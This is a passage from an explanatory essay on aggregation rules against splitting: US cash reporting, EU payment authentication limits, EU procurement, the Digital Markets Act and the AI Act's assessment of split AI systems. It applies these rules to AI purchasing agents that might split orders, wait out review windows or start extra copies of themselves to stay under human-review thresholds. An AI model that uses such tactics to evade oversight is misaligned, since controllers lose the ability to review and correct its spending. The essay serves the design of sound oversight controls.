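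A sensible test for choosing between these positions is whether the legislature considered the particular choice and allowed it. If a statute offers two ways to organise a company, a taxpayer who picks the one with the lower tax is making a choice the legislature allowed. Combining five lawful steps to reach a result that nobody considered is different. The test is hard to apply to cases like Project Soy, where Congress itself wrote the two mismatched dates.

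Drafters of a rule for AI purchasing can avoid most of that argument by stating how the rule's time limit relates to the general clause. Suppose the rule adds together all orders to one supplier within 30 days, and the agent places the second order on day 31. If the drafters specify that only orders within the period count together, the company has a safe harbour and may deliberately use it. If they specify that the period does not limit the general clause, a controller can still ask why the agent waited until day 31.

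## Adding related actions together

An aggregation rule requires related actions to be added together before the total is compared with the threshold. Tax judges decide whether several steps belong together long afterward, using evidence about plans and motives. An aggregation rule replaces most of that inquiry with arithmetic, which a controller or a program can do before each order goes out. But the drafter has to decide in advance which actions count as related, and for how long.

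### The procedure as a formula

The drafter starts with a linking key, meaning the shared feature that makes two actions count as related. It could be the person acting, the account that pays, the purpose, or the counterparty (in a purchase, the supplier). The drafter then sets a window, W, the period within which linked actions count together. Each time the agent proposes an action, the controller adds its value to the values of the linked actions already in the window and compares the sum with the review threshold, T. Review is due when

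v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ ≥ T

where v₁ to vₙ are the values of the linked actions within W, including the proposed one. A rule that checks each order separately is the same formula with n fixed at 1.

In the split purchase, T is 10,000 euros and each v is 8,400 euros. Suppose the agent places one order every ten days and the key links all five orders. The table gives the total, in euros, that a controller would see at each order.

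| Order | Day | One-day window | Thirty-day window | Whole-project window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8,400 | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| 2 | 11 | 8,400 | 16,800 | 16,800 |
| 3 | 21 | 8,400 | 25,200 | 25,200 |
| 4 | 31 | 8,400 | 25,200 | 33,600 |
| 5 | 41 | 8,400 | 25,200 | 42,000 |

The one-day window misses the purchase completely, although it would have caught the second order if the agent had placed all five on the same day. The thirty-day window catches the second order and every later one, but the oldest order drops out as each new one comes in, so the controller never sees the full price. Only the whole-project window adds up all five orders, for a total of 42,000 euros.

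None of the three catches the first order, because a sum of past actions doesn't include machines that haven't been ordered yet. To catch it, the rule would have to require the company to estimate the whole project before buying anything. The reviewer would then have a say while the project is still easy to refuse, but this depends on an honest estimate.

An operator can wait out any fixed period. Under the thirty-day rule, an agent that places an order every 30 days never triggers a review, but it takes 120 days to get from the first machine to the fifth. That delay deters a company that needs its production line running by spring, but does little to deter one that is restocking a warehouse.

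The length of the window also limits how much an agent can spend without review in the long run. With a one-day window, it could spend almost 10,000 euros every day, or about 3.6 million a year. With a thirty-day window, it could spend about 120,000 euros a year.

Fixed windows can also separate orders placed a day apart. If the rule counts by calendar month, orders on 31 January and 1 February fall into different totals. A rolling window avoids this by always looking back from the latest order. Rolling totals were a nuisance to keep in paper ledgers, but they are easy for software.

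### Choosing what links the actions

The linking key is harder to choose than the window. Linking by supplier joins the five machines only if they come from one firm. Linking by account fails if the company pays from two budgets. Linking by agent always joins the machines, but it also includes the printer paper and everything else the agent buys.

Grouping orders by purpose best matches what the review is for, because it would join the parts of one production line and leave out the paper. But an order doesn't show its purpose, so someone has to record it, usually the operator or agent that the rule is meant to check.

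A drafter can combine keys. Linking orders that share either a supplier or a project catches more splitting but also joins more unrelated purchases, while requiring both does the reverse. A longer window also joins more innocent purchases. The right balance depends on the consequences of a mistaken join. A broad key is acceptable if a mistake only means that a human spends ten minutes on a harmless order, but not if it leads to a fine.

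### Cash transactions in the United States

US banks must report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars to the Treasury. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the government's online code of federal regulations (eCFR), treats several transactions as one if the bank knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than 10,000 dollars in one business day. Transactions therefore count together, even across accounts, if the same person carries them out or if different people carry them out on the same person's behalf. The bank must include all its domestic branches and total cash paid in and cash taken out separately, so a deposit of 6,000 dollars and a withdrawal of 6,000 dollars do not count as 12,000.

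The rule applies whatever the customer's purpose. If a shopkeeper deposits 6,000 dollars in the morning and another 6,000 in the afternoon only because the till was full, the deposits still trigger a report.

The bank adds deposits together only if they count as received on the same business day, so it treats a 6,000 dollar deposit on Monday and another on Tuesday separately. Deposits made at night or over a weekend or holiday count as received on the next business day, so cash left on Saturday and Sunday is added to Monday's total. This makes the bank's work practical, but it means that whether two deposits count together can depend on the day of the week.

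The condition that the bank must know of the link protects banks from blame for connections they could not see, but it also raises the question of whose knowledge counts. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the reports, received a query about a customer who had money wired to the same recipient through two agents of one licensed business on the same day. Neither agent knew of the other transaction, but the licensee knew of both. For casinos, the regulations are explicit. CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313* reproduces the rule that a casino has the necessary knowledge if any owner, officer or employee acquires it on the job, including by examining the casino's own books and logs. A casino therefore cannot easily argue that one employee did not know what another knew.

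It is also a mistake to add unrelated actions together. One person may own a restaurant, a laundry and a car wash, each of which banks its own takings. FinCEN considered a case in which one person was the main owner of several separately incorporated businesses and had signing authority over their accounts. It ruled that common ownership does not by itself require a bank to add the businesses' cash together, and that the answer depends on all the circumstances. Later FinCEN guidance describes an earlier ruling as specific to an owner who regularly paid some businesses' expenses from another's account. Money moving between businesses is better evidence that they operate as one than common ownership is, and it is harder to disguise.

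The rule fails when a customer uses banks that do not share records. A person who deposits $6,000 at each of two unrelated banks triggers no report at either one, and neither bank has done anything wrong. Congress covered this case with the separate crime of structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bars anyone from structuring a transaction with "one or more" domestic financial institutions to evade the reports, or from helping someone else do so. The offence has no time window, so it can cover deposits made a week apart at different banks.

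Prosecutors must prove the purpose, however. In *Ratzlaf* (1994), the Supreme Court took up the separate question of what else a defendant must know about the law. The two US rules thus make up for each other's weaknesses. The bank can apply its rule mechanically, without having to ask why a customer came in twice, but that rule covers only a short window. Prosecutors can reach beyond that window if they prove the purpose.

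A related US rule, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1010*, combines a fixed period with a test of purpose. It applies to people who carry or send cash and similar instruments across the border. Amounts count together if they total more than 10,000 dollars on one calendar day or, if the purpose is to evade the reporting requirement, "on one or more days". A drafter could adapt this for purchasing. Orders would count together within 30 days whatever the reason, and over any period if the company spread them out to avoid review.

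### Small online payments in the EU

When someone in the EU pays online, the payment provider, usually a bank or card issuer, must normally confirm the payer's identity by at least two independent means, such as a password and a phone. The law calls this strong customer authentication. Because it would be tiresome for small payments, Article 16 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets providers skip it for payments of up to 30 euros that also meet one of two cumulative limits. The payer's earlier online payments since the last authentication must either total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five in a row. A parallel exemption for contactless payments in shops has limits of 50 euros, 150 euros and five payments.

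The count runs from the last authentication, however long ago that was, and a new authentication resets it to zero. A payer cannot avoid the limit by waiting, because even one small payment a month eventually adds up to it. Purpose is again irrelevant, so nobody needs to prove that the payer had a plan.

The same design would work for the purchasing agent. The counter would hold the value of all orders since the last human review, and a new review would be due when it reached 10,000 euros. The first order takes the counter to 8,400 and goes out. The second would take it to 16,800, so a human reviews that order and the counter returns to zero. The third order then goes out, the fourth needs review, and the fifth goes out. The agent never has 10,000 euros of unreviewed orders outstanding. But the reviewer of the second order may still see only 16,800 euros' worth of equipment, so the review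 file should also show what the agent plans to buy next.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts such standards, has answered many questions about how to count. According to the EBA's *Contactless payments at point of sale*, a provider may apply either the limit on value or the limit on number and need not apply both. Under the limit on number, five payments of 30 euros come to 150 euros without authentication, 50 percent more than the limit on value would allow. The EBA's *Application of limits for Strong customer authentication (SCA) exemption* explains that a provider that chooses between the limits payment by payment must check both counters each time and authenticate as soon as either reaches its limit.

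Article 16 compares its limits with "previous" payments. Read literally, it would let a payer who has spent 90 euros make another payment of 30, reaching 120, before facing a check. The EBA describes the limit as if the total itself had to stay below 100 euros. The difference hardly matters with sums this small, but with orders of 8,400 euros the literal reading would allow the purchase of the second machine without a check. A purchasing rule that borrows this design should therefore state that the sum includes the order under consideration.

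The weakest part of the EU rule is how it decides which payments to add together. The EBA's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits* responds to a bank whose customers had family accounts with several users and cards. The limits apply to the account holder, and people authorised to use the account do not get separate allowances. But the provider counts each payment instrument separately, so someone with three cards can spend up to three times the limit before the first check. That is tolerable when a bank has to issue each card, but much less so if an agent can obtain new virtual cards on demand.

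Any counter needs rules for what it counts and what resets it, and two other EBA answers address these. The EBA says that only payments the payer has successfully initiated need to count toward the total, although a provider may include others. It also says that, for contactless payments, only an authentication with the same instrument resets that instrument's counter. Otherwise, a payer could authenticate with one card to clear the count on another.

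A new Payment Services Regulation is close to adoption but has not yet changed any of this. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament has tentatively scheduled its final vote for 14 December 2026. Most of the regulation's provisions would then apply from late 2028 or 2029. The compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April gives the EBA a year from the regulation's entry into force to draft new exemptions, which may depend on the amount of a payment, how often it recurs, or both. The 30-euro and 100-euro figures may therefore change, but the new law would still allow the same kind of counter.

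The new regulation would also oblige payment providers to exchange data with each other, but this would only partly solve the problem of records scattered among institutions. Under the text from the Council of the EU, providers must exchange data when they have objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud by a user. A person who makes small lawful payments through four providers gives none of them such a reason, so no provider would see the total.

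### Public contracts in the EU

Public authorities in the EU have to advertise large contracts and run a regulated competition for them. Cuatrecasas' *New EU public contract thresholds 2026–2027* (2025) gives the thresholds for those years as 5,404,000 euros for building works and 140,000 euros for supplies and services bought by central government. An authority that would rather buy from a familiar firm has a reason to keep a contract below the threshold.

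Article 5(3) of the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) prohibits an authority from choosing a method of calculating a contract's value with the intention of escaping the directive. This is a purpose test. The article also prohibits subdividing a procurement if this has the effect of escaping the directive, "unless justified by objective reasons". This is an effect test with a defence. It does not require proof of what the official was thinking. The authority has to explain the division because it is best placed to do so.

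Whether purchases are added together depends on what is bought. Supplies count as similar if they have the same or similar uses, as various items of office furniture do, and a typical supplier would carry them in its normal range. For building projects and services, the European Court of Justice asks whether the parts serve a single economic and technical function. In a 2012 case against Germany, a town renovated a municipal hall in several phases for budgetary reasons, and the Court counted the architects' and engineers' fees for the phases together. By that standard, spreading the cost of a production line over two financial years would not justify treating it as two purchases.

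The window for a project lasts as long as the project does. For contracts that recur, such as cleaning or printer paper, the directive uses 12 months, and the authority can add up either the past year's contracts or those expected in the year ahead. In both cases, it makes the estimate before it buys. The cash and payment rules lack this advance estimate, which would have put the first of the five machines in front of a reviewer.

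The directive also covers the five departments that each need 8,400 euros' worth of equipment. In general, an authority must add together the purchases of all its units. A unit may count its purchases separately only if it is independently responsible for them, meaning it runs the procedure, makes the decision, signs the contract, and pays for it from its own budget. Departments that fill in their own forms while head office decides do not qualify. A company could adopt this test unchanged, since its accounting system already records who approved an order and which budget the money came from.

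The directive deliberately allows some splitting. When an authority divides a project into lots, it may award small ones outside the directive, provided that each supply or service lot is below 80,000 euros and that these lots together make up no more than 20% of the project's total value. On a supply project of 500,000 euros, up to 100,000 euros could be awarded this way. This gives buyers some flexibility without exempting the whole project, because the authority must first add up the value of all the lots to work out the 20% limit.

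The rule is weakest where it depends on judgment rather than arithmetic. "Similar", "objective reasons" and "a single function" are all open to argument, and an authority can buy one machine in good faith and later find that it needs four more. The European Union directive does at least require evidence. Under its recitals on the opposite practice, bundling separable items into one contract, an authority's intention to treat the items as indivisible is not enough. The authority needs objective evidence of a technical or economic reason, as when a single building will contain both its own offices and a car park for a private operator to run.

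In September 2026, the European Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the directive, with a political target of finishing negotiations by the end of 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act*. The proposed thresholds are close to the current ones, according to Mondaq's *New EU Public Procurement Regime* (2026).

### Digital platforms that divide their services

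The Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on the largest online platforms, aggregates a company's services instead of its transactions. A company is presumed to be a "gatekeeper", with a long list of extra duties, if it meets both a size test and a user test. To meet the size test, its whole corporate group must have had annual EU turnover of at least 7.5 billion euros in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least 75 billion euros in the last one. To meet the user test, one of its core services must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of those three years.

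Article 13(1) forbids a company to segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split its services, by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means, in order to circumvent those thresholds. The words "in order to" make this a purpose test. But under the same Article, no such practice prevents the Commission from designating the company as a gatekeeper. The Commission can also demand any information it needs to establish whether a company has split its services. The main consequence is therefore that the split does not prevent designation, which is more useful to a supervisor than a fine several years later.

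Common corporate control is one way to link services, so a company can't separate them by moving one into a subsidiary. It is harder to decide when two services count as one, which under the Act's annex depends largely on what people use them for. In 2023, Apple argued that its App Store was five separate stores, for phones, tablets, computers, televisions and watches, and that Safari was three separate browsers. On that view, only the iPhone versions were large enough for the Act to cover. The Commission rejected the argument because people use the store and the browser for the same purpose on every device.

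That dispute was about how to count, and it involved no finding that Apple had divided anything to escape the law. As of December 2026, there is no known decision enforcing the ban on fragmentation. The first fines under the Act, 500 million euros for Apple and 200 million for Meta in April 2025, concerned other duties. There may be no cases because the ban deters splitting, or because few companies are close enough to the thresholds for splitting to be worthwhile. A platform with 200 million users would have to split into at least five pieces, and its users would notice.

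The Act also lets the Commission designate a company that falls short of a threshold, after the Commission investigates the company's actual position in the market. It did so in April 2024 for the iPad's operating system, which had fewer end users than the threshold but far more business users than required. A regulator with this power has less need to prove splitting, but companies near a threshold are less certain whether they will be designated.

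### When an agent takes thousands of small actions

These rules assume that linked actions are fairly rare. Most people do not make several large cash deposits in a day, so two are worth checking. But an agent that places 300 orders a day, at an average of 40 euros, spends 12,000 euros a day without splitting any purchase.

If the rule adds up everything the agent buys within a rolling thirty-day window, the total passes 10,000 euros with the 250th order on the first day. It then stays above the threshold as long as the agent keeps working normally, so a human would again have to read all three hundred orders a day.

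A counter that restarts after each review works much better. Each review clears at least 10,000 euros of spending, so an agent that spends 3 million euros a year can cause at most 300 reviews, roughly one per working day, however finely it splits its purchases. But the typical review would cover about 250 minor orders, and a person who checks 250 orders for paper and toner every day will soon stop looking closely.

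Grouping orders by a narrower key gives reviewers cases more worth examining. A company might link orders for the same project or from the same supplier over a year, and keep the agent-wide counter as a backstop with a higher threshold, perhaps 100,000 euros. Linking by project or supplier would show a controller the five machines as soon as the agent ordered the second, if the project label is accurate or the supplier is the same. The agent-wide counter would eventually alert a reviewer to a purchase spread over five suppliers with five innocent-looking labels.

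Whatever key is used to add actions together must be tied to the company, not to the running copy of the software. The EBA's treatment of family accounts is a good model, because people who act for the account holder share one allowance. Its separate counters for each card are a poor model, because if each copy of an agent had its own counter, the company could get a fresh allowance of almost 10,000 euros by starting another copy, at practically no cost.

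If five copies of the agent submit orders in the same second, each may read a total of zero and treat its own 8,400 euro order as below the threshold. The system therefore has to add each order to the total when an agent proposes it, before checking the next one, and subtract it if the order fails. If the system counted only completed orders, as the EBA permits for payments, it would miss any that were still in progress.

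Agents make aggregation easier in one respect. The US knowledge condition exists because a teller in one branch might not know what happened in another. A company whose agents place every order through a single system has all the records and little excuse for not adding them up. It is more like the casino under US law than the bank. This holds only within the company, because agents that buy through several outside platforms recreate the problem of the customer with two banks.

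Many agent actions, such as deleting records, sending messages or changing who has access to a file, have no price. A rule has to count these actions instead, as the limit of five consecutive payments does. For example, it could require review once an agent has deleted 1,000 customer records since the last review, whether in one command or a thousand. Counting works when the actions are alike and the harm grows with their number, but it works badly when the harm comes from combining actions. If an agent exports a list of patient numbers with diagnoses, and later a list of patient numbers with names, those two actions are enough to match names to diagnoses, and a threshold above two would not trigger a review.

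For ordinary purchasing, the simplest solution may be to review the plan rather than each order. EU payment law allows this in two ways. Under the European Commission's regulation, a payer who sets up a series of equal payments to one payee authenticates once, at the start. A payer can also approve a batch of payments with a single code, which is tied to the total amount and the specified payees. Similarly, a company could have a human approve 42,000 euros of equipment from named suppliers, and that approval would apply whether the agent placed one order or fifty. As a necessary safeguard, the payment rules invalidate the code if the amount or the payee changes, and the payer has to approve the payment again.

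## When several AI components count as one system

A provider could build a high-risk AI system as several modules that each look harmless. A financial controller can detect a split purchase by adding up the prices on the orders, but AI components have no prices to add. The European Commission's approach, which is still in draft, is to look at what the components do together.

### How a system becomes high-risk

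Article 6 of the Act has two routes to high-risk status. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. Article 6(2) covers stand-alone systems intended for a use listed in Annex III. The annex names particular uses in eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. Under employment, for example, it names placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. A use missing from the annex is not high-risk under Article 6(2), however harmful it might be, unless the Commission adds it.

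The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This gives providers a good deal of control over how their systems are classified, which the European Commission tries to limit in its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service does not remove it from the intended purpose if the provider advertises the product to recruiters. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended too.

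The purchasing agent is outside the annex as long as it chooses between offers. The Commission explains in a footnote that a system for evaluating tenders is not high-risk merely because a sole trader might submit one, provided its use does not amount to selecting or excluding the sole trader rather than the proposal. If the company also let its agent rank freelance technicians to install the machines, the agent would probably be high-risk, because the annex covers access to self-employment.

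### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four conditions, and meeting any one is enough. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews. It may improve the result of work that a human has already completed, such as by flagging contradictions in a finished report. It may detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, provided it does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. An audit of old, anonymised hiring records would qualify. Or it may do a preparatory task for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer will need.

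The European Commission reads all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A program performs a procedural task when it files visa documents under "identity" or "travel itinerary", but not when it labels them "useful" or "less useful", because that is a value judgement. A program that rewrites a human's decision in clearer language improves it, but one that proposes a substantially different decision replaces it.

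A system that profiles people cannot use any of the exemptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability, health or performance at work. Predicting which applicants will do well in a job is profiling, but grouping them by age or height is not necessarily profiling. A hiring tool can also lose the exemption by profiling people other than the applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring loses it because the tool evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process.

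### Why the Commission assesses divided systems as a whole

All four conditions describe tasks, and a provider can break almost any decision into small tasks. One system the Commission treats as exempt checks whether an applicant for a legal job belongs to the bar, and returns only "confirmed" or "not confirmed". Suppose a provider builds ten such checks, each for a different fact about the applicant, and ranks applicants by their number of confirmations. Each check looks like the exempt one, but the total is a suitability score, and the Commission regards systems that score applicants as high-risk. The five orders of 8,400 euros had the same structure.

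Under paragraph 75 of the draft, "split architectures are assessed as a whole". If several AI systems form part of a more complex one, and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the European Commission would classify the combination as a single system. Any exemption that a module could have claimed on its own then no longer applies. The same applies to AI agents that work through linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

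This aggregation rule links components by the decision they contribute to. Two components count as one system if both help decide whether the same applicant gets an interview. The rule sets no time window, so one could run in March and the other in May. The rule also doesn't require anyone to show why the provider divided the system. The Commission's stated aim is to prevent circumvention, but its proposed test is based on effect, so it would also cover a provider that built separate modules because they are easier to maintain.

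Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. The Commission treats a function as outside the high-risk rules altogether, with no need for an exemption, if it is separable, the provider puts it into service independently, and it contributes nothing to a high-risk purpose.

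Paragraph 90 restates the rule as a limit on the exemption, but less carefully. It withdraws the exemption from a system if its outputs and those of other systems jointly influence a decision, "or" if it is part of a complex interconnected system, such as an agentic one. Read literally, the second condition would deny the exemption to every component that an agent uses, even a calendar. Paragraph 90 cites paragraph 72, which is about something else. The intended reference is almost certainly paragraph 75, which covers linked actions only if they serve a high-risk purpose together. Reading paragraph 90 with paragraph 75 removes most of the problem, but the Commission should correct the text before adopting it.

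A provider might also try to change a system's classification by adding a person to the process, one of the tactics that Yew and colleagues describe. Under paragraph 70, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system falls within Annex III, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing it took a system out of that category. Paragraph 71 lets the provider use the human's role as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work, but that role is not an exemption in itself. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) advises employers that the system's actual influence on the decision matters more than who formally makes it.

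### A recruitment package, component by component

Suppose a software company sells a retailer a package for hiring store managers. An extractor takes each applicant's qualifications and work history from the CV and puts them in a table. A ranker scores and orders the applicants. A drafter writes a recommendation naming ten people to interview and sends it to the regional manager, who decides.

The extractor would be exempt on its own. The European Commission gives nearly the same example, a system that organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. The extractor does not evaluate people, so it does not profile them.

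The ranker is high-risk even on its own. A score is a value judgement, so ranking is not a narrow procedural task. Using personal data to predict who would make a good manager is also profiling, which rules out every exemption. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a matching tool that lists the "top 5 candidates", even though recruiters may override it.

The drafter's position depends on what a human has done before it starts. If the regional manager had already assessed the applicants and written down a choice, a drafter that only tidied the wording would be improving completed human work, but in this package no human has assessed anyone yet. The Commission considers a specific recommendation to play a decisive role in a decision, so the drafter's work cannot be treated as mere preparation for one.

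| Component | Assessed alone | Assessed within the package |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Exempt | High-risk |
| Ranker | High-risk | High-risk |
| Drafter | High-risk, unless it only edits a human's finished recommendation | High-risk |
| Detector of exact duplicate files | Exempt | Probably still exempt |

Dividing the package this way gains the provider little, since it exempts only the extractor. But the extractor's mistakes can harm applicants. If it fails to recognise a foreign diploma and leaves the field blank, the ranker will work as designed and still put a qualified person near the bottom. When the whole package counts as one system, the provider must meet the Act's requirements on accuracy and risk management for the extractor too, which would otherwise be exempt.

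The provider would gain more by replacing the ranker with the ten separate checks. A spreadsheet could then do the counting and sorting, and it is not an AI system under the Act because it follows fixed formulas and infers nothing. The provider could make a weak argument that paragraph 75 does not apply, because the paragraph begins with "several AI systems" and the spreadsheet is not one. But the ten checks are AI systems, and their joint outputs influence who gets an interview, whichever program adds them up. Still, one more sentence in the final guidelines would settle the point.

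### When a duplicate-file detector is separable

Applicants often send the same CV twice. The Act's recitals mention detecting duplicates as a typical narrow procedural task, so few components have a stronger case for separate treatment than a duplicate detector. Whether it is separable still depends on what it does with a duplicate.

In the simplest version, the detector compares files, marks exact copies and leaves them where they are. The ranker scores each applicant as it would without the detector. This version should keep its exemption. If the retailer ran the same program on its whole inbox, including invoices, before it bought the hiring package, the program may well be outside the high-risk rules altogether.

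A second version of the detector looks for near-duplicates and keeps only one. If an applicant sends a corrected CV on Thursday, the ranker may still use Monday's, which omits a licence the job requires. The detector might also treat two sisters with the same surname, address and CV template as one applicant. Because this version determines which CVs reach the ranker, it contributes to the examination of individual cases and is part of the high-risk system. The European Commission makes a similar distinction for visa files, where software may mark exact duplicates but may not filter out or hide documents.

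The retailer can test a component by asking whether it changes the information or criteria used to judge an applicant. This is better than removing the component and seeing whether anyone's result changes, which works for the second version but is too strict for the first. Without the detector, someone who applied twice could take two of the ten places on the interview list, and the person in eleventh place would lose out. Marking the copy lets a clerk delete it, which changes that person's result, but nobody would say that the detector had assessed anyone. Paragraph 76 avoids this problem because it covers influence on the examination of a case, not every effect on the outcome.

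A component can also stop being separable later. Suppose the provider finds that people who apply twice tend to stay longer in the job, and starts passing the duplicate flag to the ranker as a sign of enthusiasm. The detector now contributes to the score, even though its code hasn't changed. A provider that relies on separability therefore has to keep checking where each component's output goes.

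### Self-assessment and registration

The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must document its assessment before releasing the system. Under the draft, this document should describe the system's purpose, explain why the system falls within Annex III, state which condition the provider relies on and why, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must give the document to an authority on request, and must also register the exempted system in the EU database, which the European Commission encourages customers to check before buying.

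These duties are far less burdensome than the full high-risk procedure, and they create a record that an authority can use. If one provider registers an extractor, a fact checker and a sorting tool for job applications, each as a narrow procedural task, an official who sees the three entries together has good reason to ask whether they are one product. The official will not see components that the provider considers outside Annex III from the start, because those do not have to be registered.

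*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the registration duty but shortened the form. Providers of exempted systems no longer have to enter a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or list the member states where the system is available, but they must still name the condition they rely on. In the recitals, the legislators describe registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, and the shorter form as more proportionate. The change seems to save providers little work, since they have to write the full assessment anyway. It also means that customers and researchers can no longer read the reasons in the database, though authorities can still ask for them.

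### Article 80 and the fines for misclassification

Under Article 80, a national market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to doubt an exemption can evaluate the system. If it finds the system to be high-risk, it can require the provider to bring the system into compliance and take corrective action by a deadline. This part of Article 80 is an effect test, so a provider that made an honest mistake about a separable component has to correct it just as a dishonest provider would.

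Under Article 80, a provider is liable to a fine if it misclassified a system in order to circumvent the high-risk requirements. It can also be fined if it fails to correct the problem in time, whatever its original motive. A provider that made an honest mistake therefore has a chance to correct it, and the authority can order the correction first, without proving intent.

Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, for instance in its written assessment, can be fined up to 7.5 million euros or 1%. The Act's highest fines are for prohibited practices and do not apply here.

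For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine for misclassification is 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. The European Union has extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. The maximum for a small mid-cap with a turnover of 100 million euros has therefore fallen from 15 million euros to 3 million.

The amending regulation also changed who supervises many agents. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, now has sole responsibility for supervising most systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models. This also applies when another company in the same group makes the system, so moving the product into a subsidiary does not change the supervisor. The AI Office can impose fines at the 15-million-euro level for any infringement of the Act by a provider it supervises. It can also impose daily penalties of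 up to 5% of average daily turnover until the provider complies with an order.

Using modules from unrelated companies can still divide supervision. If a model developer sells the retailer a ranker and an independent firm sells it the extractor, the AI Office supervises the ranker's provider and a national authority supervises the extractor's, so each might see only one of the two modules. The regulation requires the authorities to cooperate. A national authority can also ask the AI Office to look into a system, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it intends to act.

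### The draft and the new dates

As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have adopted final guidelines. Article 6 required them by 2 February 2026, and even the draft appeared more than three months after that deadline. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended its consultation from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider may disagree with paragraph 75 and say so in its assessment, but the authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading.

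There is time to debate this, because the amending regulation postponed the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, so firms should not count on a further delay.

The later dates also give providers longer to use a transitional rule. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, one unit lawfully on the market in time is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

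The software company could take advantage of this by splitting changes over time. It could sell the retailer its package in November 2027, then replace the ranker's inputs in one update, its scoring method in another and the drafter in a third. Each change might look minor, though together they would make a new product. The amended Article 111 has no rule on whether successive changes count together. Comparing the current design with the one on the market at the cut-off date, instead of with the previous version, would solve the problem. The word "significant" seems broad enough to allow this.

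### Is "genuinely separable" clear enough?

The Commission does not define its key phrase, and providers have reason to complain. The detector example shows how much can depend on the phrase's meaning, and a small firm may not be able to afford legal advice on it. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemptions may be narrower than many providers expect. A cautious provider might register nothing as exempt and treat everything near a hiring decision as high-risk, or might leave out a useful component to avoid the paperwork.

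Whether a component is separable matters only when it is linked to a system that is already high-risk. The provider has to assess and document that system anyway, so including the component only extends that work. The burden is heavier for an independent firm that sells only the extractor and doesn't know which customers will connect it to a ranker. The extractor's classification depends on the purpose the firm sets and advertises, and Data Protection Report points out that a customer that builds its own CV-sifting agent can take on a provider's duties.

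A numerical test would be clearer, but it is hard to think of one that would work. If the Commission exempted any component that contributed less than 10% of a score, a provider could spread the score across eleven components. The phrase "materially influence" is harder to evade in this way, but its vagueness also makes it harder to apply. More worked examples would help honest firms more than a tighter definition would, particularly examples in which the same component is separable in one configuration and not in another.

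### Whether the approach suits AI agents

Gardhouse and colleagues have a more basic objection to the Act itself. They argue that it assumes clearly separate roles for the parties involved, fixed system boundaries and stable risks. An agent strains all three assumptions because it can choose its tools and change its plan while it works. They also point out that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones, so many of the Act's strictest duties may never apply to them.

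Paragraph 75 partly answers this by grouping components according to the decision they influence, so a system's boundary need not match the boundaries between pieces of software. If an agent uses one tool to read CVs today and a different one tomorrow, both belong to the system that decides who gets an interview. A rule that listed the modules in advance would be out of date as soon as the agent switched tools.

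It does less to address the problem of timing. The provider has to classify the system by its intended purpose before release, while an agent may assemble its own combination of tools months later. Suppose the retailer asks a general office agent to "deal with the applications". The agent finds a document reader, a scoring tool and an email program, and uses them to reject forty applicants. No provider configured those three tools as a recruitment system. The agent's provider may have clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, and each tool may have an innocent purpose.

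The Commission's rule on broadly marketed systems would cover some of these cases, because a provider that never ruled out recruitment would be treated as intending it. In others, responsibility may pass to the retailer. But both results depend on someone reconstructing what the agent did, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that authorities which monitor systems only intermittently have the tools or staff to do this. They describe a wider "many hands" problem, in which several companies each control part of an agent's behaviour and duties based on one provider's disclosures do not cover how the parts combine.

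A provider could reduce the difficulty by limiting which decisions an agent may influence, as well as stating its purpose. If the office agent had no permission to open job applications or write to applicants, its classification would be based on a restriction that an authority could test. The retailer would then have to deliberately allow the agent to do recruitment tasks, and whoever did so would know that the high-risk rules applied.

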